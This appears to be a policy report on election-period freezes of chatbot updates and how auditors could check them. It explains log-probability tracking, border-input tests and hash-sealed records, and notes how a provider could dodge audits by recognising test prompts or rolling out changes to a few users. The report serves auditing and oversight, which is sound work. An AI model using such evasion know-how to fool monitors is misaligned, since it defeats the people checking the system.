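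Felstead writes about pauses in development. His main example is *Coordinated Pausing*, in which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, while others pause work on similar models. According to the California State Senate, three state lawmakers made a related proposal in 2026 for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up. An election freeze would be far shorter and would only delay releases. A court might consider it less harmful to customers, but it would still be an agreement between competitors about when to release products.

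The legal risk depends on how developers coordinate:

| Arrangement | Legal risk in the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer adopts its own freeze | Low | Rivals may not follow |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Uncertain | Courts may see an indirect agreement |
| Developers agree on common dates | High | Lawsuits could last for years |
| Congress requires a freeze | Low under competition law | Possible free speech challenge |

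The features that would make a joint freeze effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for leaving, would also be good evidence of an illegal agreement. For now, the practical course is for each developer to publish its own policy and follow it whatever the others do. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their advice on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead suggests that the agencies explain how they would treat joint safety measures.

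### Models that anyone can download

A freeze cannot affect an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. They can run it on their own computers, remove its safeguards and retrain it to support a candidate. A campaign that wanted to produce deceptive material in the last week before an election could use one of these models.

This limits what a freeze can achieve, but developers should still avoid publishing new weights during a window. A company that finds a fault in a hosted chatbot can restore the old version within hours, but it cannot recall weights from thousands of computers, so a fault in them is much more likely to last until the vote. Withholding the weights in one country won't work, because people everywhere can download the files. Developers have to choose between delaying the release worldwide for a few of the largest elections and accepting the risk.

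With open weights, an election office can also run its own copy of a model, which nobody else can change during the campaign. It can test that copy in the summer and keep it until the count is over, without relying on a developer's promise.

### Looking partisan

Almost any decision about an election can look like an attempt to influence it. When WhatsApp delayed Communities in Brazil, Bolsonaro said its plans for the rest of the world were no problem but that "making an exception in Brazil is unacceptable", according to Euronews (2022). He had won in 2018 with help from mass messaging on WhatsApp. He believed the electoral court had ordered the delay, but Global Voices (2022) reports that it had not. The company may have had a good reason, but a special rule for one country was easy for him to attack.

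US developers face similar suspicion. Bernard notes that critics on the right accuse AI companies of building models biased against conservatives, and that Trump threatened Mark Zuckerberg with prison over his politically neutral 2020 donation to election offices. A freeze could attract the same anger if one party expected the delayed model to treat it more fairly, or considered the current model biased against it.

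Publishing the dates at least a year ahead would help, because nobody would know yet who would be leading in the polls or which updates would be ready when the window began. The developer should apply the same rule to every country on its list, whoever governs it. Bolsonaro would have had a weaker complaint if WhatsApp had already delayed features before elections in France and the United States.

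Exceptions to a freeze are harder to defend than its dates, because the developer makes them during the campaign and a party may gain from them. If one campaign reports a false statement about its candidate and the developer corrects it within an hour, the other campaign will expect the same speed. A public log of requests, with the time each one took and the reason for any refusal, would let both campaigns compare how the developer treated them.

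## How outsiders could check that a freeze was kept

Voters and campaigns cannot tell by reading a chatbot's answers whether its developer kept a freeze. The wording varies between conversations even when nobody has changed anything, and a careful edit to a system prompt can leave most answers looking the same. Outsiders can run statistical tests on the live system, but they also need records that only the developer can provide.

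### What an audit must establish

| What the auditor has to establish | Main evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed outside the exceptions | Repeated tests from outside, sealed records from inside | Small changes, or changes for a few users, are hard to notice |
| Each exception had a good reason | The developer's record of the change and its tests | The developer wrote the record |
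| The developer did not hold back a needed fix | Error reports, and daily tests for wrong answers | A missing fix leaves no entry in a change log |

An auditor needs to look for withheld fixes as well as changes, because a developer could ship nothing for the whole window while its chatbot gave out a wrong ballot deadline every day. The auditor can ask the chatbot the same few hundred voting questions each day and compare the answers with official sources. For each error, the developer's records should show when somebody reported it, when engineers confirmed it and when the correction went live. The tiered rule lets a developer correct a voting fact after normal checks, so the developer would have to explain a confirmed error that lasted four days.

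For each exception, the auditor should read the change itself and repeat the tests, since the developer's stated reason may explain only part of the change.

### Log probability tracking

Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Some services send programmers the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. Two versions of a model may both reply "Hello" even though one gave that token a probability of 61% and the other 55%.

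Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these numbers to detect changes that a service has not announced. Their test has four steps:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output.
2. Record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Services return between 5 and 20 of them.
3. Repeat this several times in each of two periods, and average the results for each token.
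4. Calculate how far apart the two sets of averages are.

The numbers need to be averaged because they vary slightly even when the model stays the same. Servers process many users' requests together and may run on different chips, and both affect how the servers round their calculations.

The difference between the periods is

*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared, *a*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* in the first period, and *b*ᵢ is its average in the second. If a token is missing from one response, the researchers give it the lowest value in that response.

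Suppose an auditor sends "x" four times before a freeze and four times during it, and gets these invented results:

| First token | Average before | Average during | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 (61%) | −0.60 (55%) | 0.10 |
| "It" | −1.60 (20%) | −1.40 (25%) | 0.20 |
| "The" | −3.00 (5%) | −3.15 (4%) | 0.15 |

*S* is the average of the last column, 0.15. To find out whether chance could explain it, the auditor uses a permutation test, which randomly splits the eight responses into two groups of four and recalculates *S*. There are 70 possible splits. If each token's values before the freeze don't overlap with its values during it, only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give an *S* as large as 0.15. The probability of such a result by chance is therefore 2/70, or about 3%.

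To measure their method's accuracy, the researchers altered each of five small open models in 58 ways, for example by training it a little more, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise. They compared the method with two others.

| Method | What the auditor sends | Detection score | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
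| Exam questions | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, with answers of 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

The score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for one model at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1.

Model equality testing, which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published in 2025, compares whole answers position by position. Let *W*₁ be the average number of positions at which two answers from the first period agree, *W*₂ the same average for the second period, and *B* the average for two answers from different periods. The test calculates *W*₁ + *W*₂ − 2*B*. If answers from the same period agree at an average of 30 positions, and answers from different periods at 27, the result is 6. A result near zero means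 the auditor has found no difference.

The uncertainty ranges for log probability tracking (0.864–0.958) and the exam (0.802–0.944) overlap, so the overall scores alone don't establish that tracking is more accurate. Tracking did better on the smallest changes and could detect a single step of extra training. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of retraining that changes the weights much less.

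Cost matters less for a freeze than for permanent monitoring, and an election auditor could afford all three methods. Hourly checks of one model over an 18-day window would cost less than a cent with log probability tracking, about $7 with model equality testing and about $16 with the exam.

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one company's service giving programmers access to one model. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none and xAI's 14 had one. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, many hosted by companies other than their developers.

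Most of these changes remain unconfirmed. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

The live study also ignored small shifts, counting a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The 0.15 in the example would not have counted. Such a strict limit makes sense because an auditor who tested every hour for 18 days would run 432 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 22 of them would give false alarms.

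### B3IT, a test that needs only text

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for detecting changes in services that don't reveal probabilities.

Programmers can often set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the most probable token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. On a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny rounding differences decide between them, and the first token varies from run to run. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that the same token is chosen every time. The researchers proved that as the temperature approaches zero, border inputs become extremely sensitive to small changes in the model, while other prompts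 become almost useless for detecting them.

To find border inputs, an auditor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then sends five of them 50 times each to establish how often each answer normally appears. Every later check sends the same five prompts three times each and measures

distance = ½ × Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

where *p*ᵢ is answer *i*'s original share and *q*ᵢ is its new share. If a prompt used to produce "A" and "B" equally often and now produces "A" three times out of three, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

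An unchanged model would give three identical answers to such a prompt a quarter of the time, so the method averages over several prompts. If all five prompts are even ties, an unchanged model has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving three identical answers to every one. With hourly checks, that rate would still produce at least one false alarm in about a third of 18-day windows, so the auditor should repeat a surprising result before reporting it.

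In tests on nine altered open models, B3IT scored 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method, a version of model equality testing, scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Log probability tracking did slightly better than B3IT where it was available.

The researchers found border inputs at 78% of 131 live endpoints. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and detected lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matched an entry in the public change log of Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. According to the log, the company redirected users of one Mistral model to an entirely different model on 29 January. Checking these endpoints hourly would have cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint.

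The trial is weaker evidence about the models most voters use, because the researchers mainly chose cheap endpoints. Their rule for confirming a change, which required at least four days of stable results before the change and four days after it, would also be too slow for an election. An auditor using it could not confirm a change made three days before the vote until after polling day, and would never have counted a 16-hour fault like Grok's in July 2025.

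### What tests from outside can miss

Of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many companies' models, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. The ten providers in the live tracking study did not include Anthropic or Google. Companies can also make testing harder. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. At the same prices, this would raise the yearly cost of tracking from $0.14 to only about $1.70, but a company could stop providing the probabilities altogether.

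B3IT avoids that problem but is harder to use on models that reason before they answer. The researchers could not use it at two endpoints because the service hid the reasoning, including the first token. Even when an auditor can see the reasoning, it adds to the cost of every check.

A larger problem is that both methods test the interface for programmers, while most voters use consumer apps. An app usually doesn't let users set the temperature or see probabilities. A developer could also rewrite the instructions in its app without changing the programmers' version, so the auditor has to put ordinary questions to the app too and compare the answers.

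Sending "x" also tests only part of the system. The laboratory experiments altered models' weights, so the detection scores don't measure how well either method finds an edited system prompt. Such an edit would often affect the first token, because the model processes its instructions before the user's message. But a filter that acts only on questions about candidates, or a rule that sends political questions to a different model, wouldn't affect the reply to "x", so outsiders would need to send political questions to find those changes.

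Changes that reach only some users are harder still to find. Suppose a developer secretly gives a new version to a random 1% of accounts during the freeze. An auditor with 100 test accounts has a 63% chance of getting it on at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and needs about 300 accounts for a 95% chance. If the freeze applies in only one country, the test accounts must be in that country. Even faults that affect many users can take weeks to identify, as happened in 2025 when bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers and, at their worst, affected 16% of requests to one model.

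Tests can also raise false alarms. New chips or server software can shift a model's probabilities, and a company may well add servers to handle the extra questions on election night. Web search also changes the answers whenever the news changes. An auditor can reduce this problem by switching search off where possible and including questions whose answers should not depend on the date, as Cen and colleagues did in 2024.

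A repaired safeguard, a biased new instruction and a batch of new chips could all set off the same alarm, so the auditor should ask the developer which entry in its change log explains it. If no entry does, the developer has either left a change out of the log or failed to notice one.

A dishonest developer could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old version. Volkswagen did something similar with software that detected emissions tests and reduced its diesel cars' pollution during them. Auditors can make this harder by changing their prompts often and keeping them secret until the window ends. B3IT would give them many prompts to choose from, since trying 20,000 prompts on each of nine models turned up between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model.

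### Records from inside the company

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated change log | Which changes the developer disclosed, and when | Whether the list is complete |
| Version identifier | Which model the developer claims to have supplied | Whether filters, instructions or search changed around it |
| Published system prompt | The wording the developer made public | Whether the app used that wording and nothing else |
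| Sealed cryptographic record | That a file is the same as it was on the day of sealing | Whether the servers were running that file |

The first three records depend on the developer's honesty, but they are useful because they give outsiders specific claims to test. Together AI's log, for example, confirmed a change that had first appeared as a statistical signal. A version identifier works best if it includes a date, because the undated name "gpt-4o" began to refer to a different version in October 2024. Published prompts can also be incomplete. xAI blamed Grok's July 2025 fault on code that restored old instructions, which might not have appeared in a published copy of the usual prompt.

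A sealed record lets a developer commit to a version without revealing it. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

At the start of the window, the developer adds a long random number to each file containing the model's weights, system prompt, filters or routing rules, then calculates a fingerprint for each. The random numbers prevent anyone from guessing a short system prompt and checking the guess against the fingerprint. The developer publishes the fingerprints somewhere it cannot alter them, such as an archive run by another organisation. After the window, it gives the files and random numbers to the auditor, so the public never needs to see them. If the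 auditor calculates the same fingerprints, these are the files that the developer fingerprinted at the start.

The same technique can protect the change log. Each new entry gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(entry *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

*H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ is the fingerprint of entry *i*. If the developer publishes the latest fingerprint every evening, it cannot later delete or reword an old entry without changing all the fingerprints that follow. This would stop the developer from inventing a good reason for an exception after a complaint, but engineers could still leave a change out of the log.

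An auditor can combine sealed files with outside tests to check what the servers were running. During the window, testers save several thousand of the chatbot's answers at random times, along with any search results it used. Afterwards, the auditor runs the sealed version on the same questions. Some answers will differ by chance, but a cluster of mismatches on one afternoon would suggest that users weren't getting the sealed version then. A method called Token-DiFR already compares a service's output with a trusted copy's in this way.

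Stronger proofs exist but are not yet practical for a popular chatbot. One system, zkLLM, can prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular model. According to Chauvin and colleagues, each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. A faster alternative, TOPLOC, still needs the developer's cooperation.

### What EU and Illinois law require

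Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks of their services at least once a year, and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Those risks include negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes".

These duties will soon apply to ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The deadline falls before France's presidential election in the spring.

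Article 34 covers election risks but sets no dates tied to elections. If OpenAI wanted to launch a voting assistant in France the week before the vote, it would probably have to assess the risks first, but it could launch as soon as it had dealt with what it found. The duty also depends on the developer recognising that a change is critical. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so it might not have done an assessment. The Commission's election guidelines recommend dates for having safeguards in place, but they don't include a freeze.

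The designation also requires yearly independent audits under the rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it will also allow vetted researchers to request data for studies of systemic risks, including risks to elections. Researchers could ask for the dates of changes during a campaign, although OpenAI might object that these dates are trade secrets.

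It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If regulators disagree, an auditor might examine a change to search and ignore a new system prompt for ordinary chat.

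Illinois has the strongest AI audit rule of any US state. The rule is part of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. California and New York have similar safety laws, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

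From 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

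The audit would not normally cover an election freeze. It checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on catastrophic risk, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The listed causes are help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, and a model escaping human control. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong deadline fits none of these, and the Act's audit and reporting rules contain nothing about election timing.

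One of its other duties could still help outsiders. A developer that releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model must publish a report that includes the release date, which anyone could compare with the dates of a promised freeze. But the developer decides what counts as a substantial modification, and an edit to a system prompt or filter would rarely qualify.

A developer could try to get its freeze covered by the audit by adding it to the safety framework that the Act requires. The Act also makes large developers follow their frameworks and bans misleading statements about whether they do. But the framework is meant for catastrophic risks, so an auditor might reasonably leave the freeze out. A yearly report could also arrive long after the vote, when a complaint about the election would be too late. It would work better to hire an auditor under a separate contract, who would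 start before the window opens and report within a few weeks of its end.

Breaking a public promise could have legal consequences even without a special law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, and it has often done so when companies broke their own privacy promises. It could do the same to a developer that advertised an election freeze and secretly ignored it. The commission would have to prove that the developer made a change, which would be much easier if the developer had sealed its files at the start and outsiders had saved the chatbot's answers.
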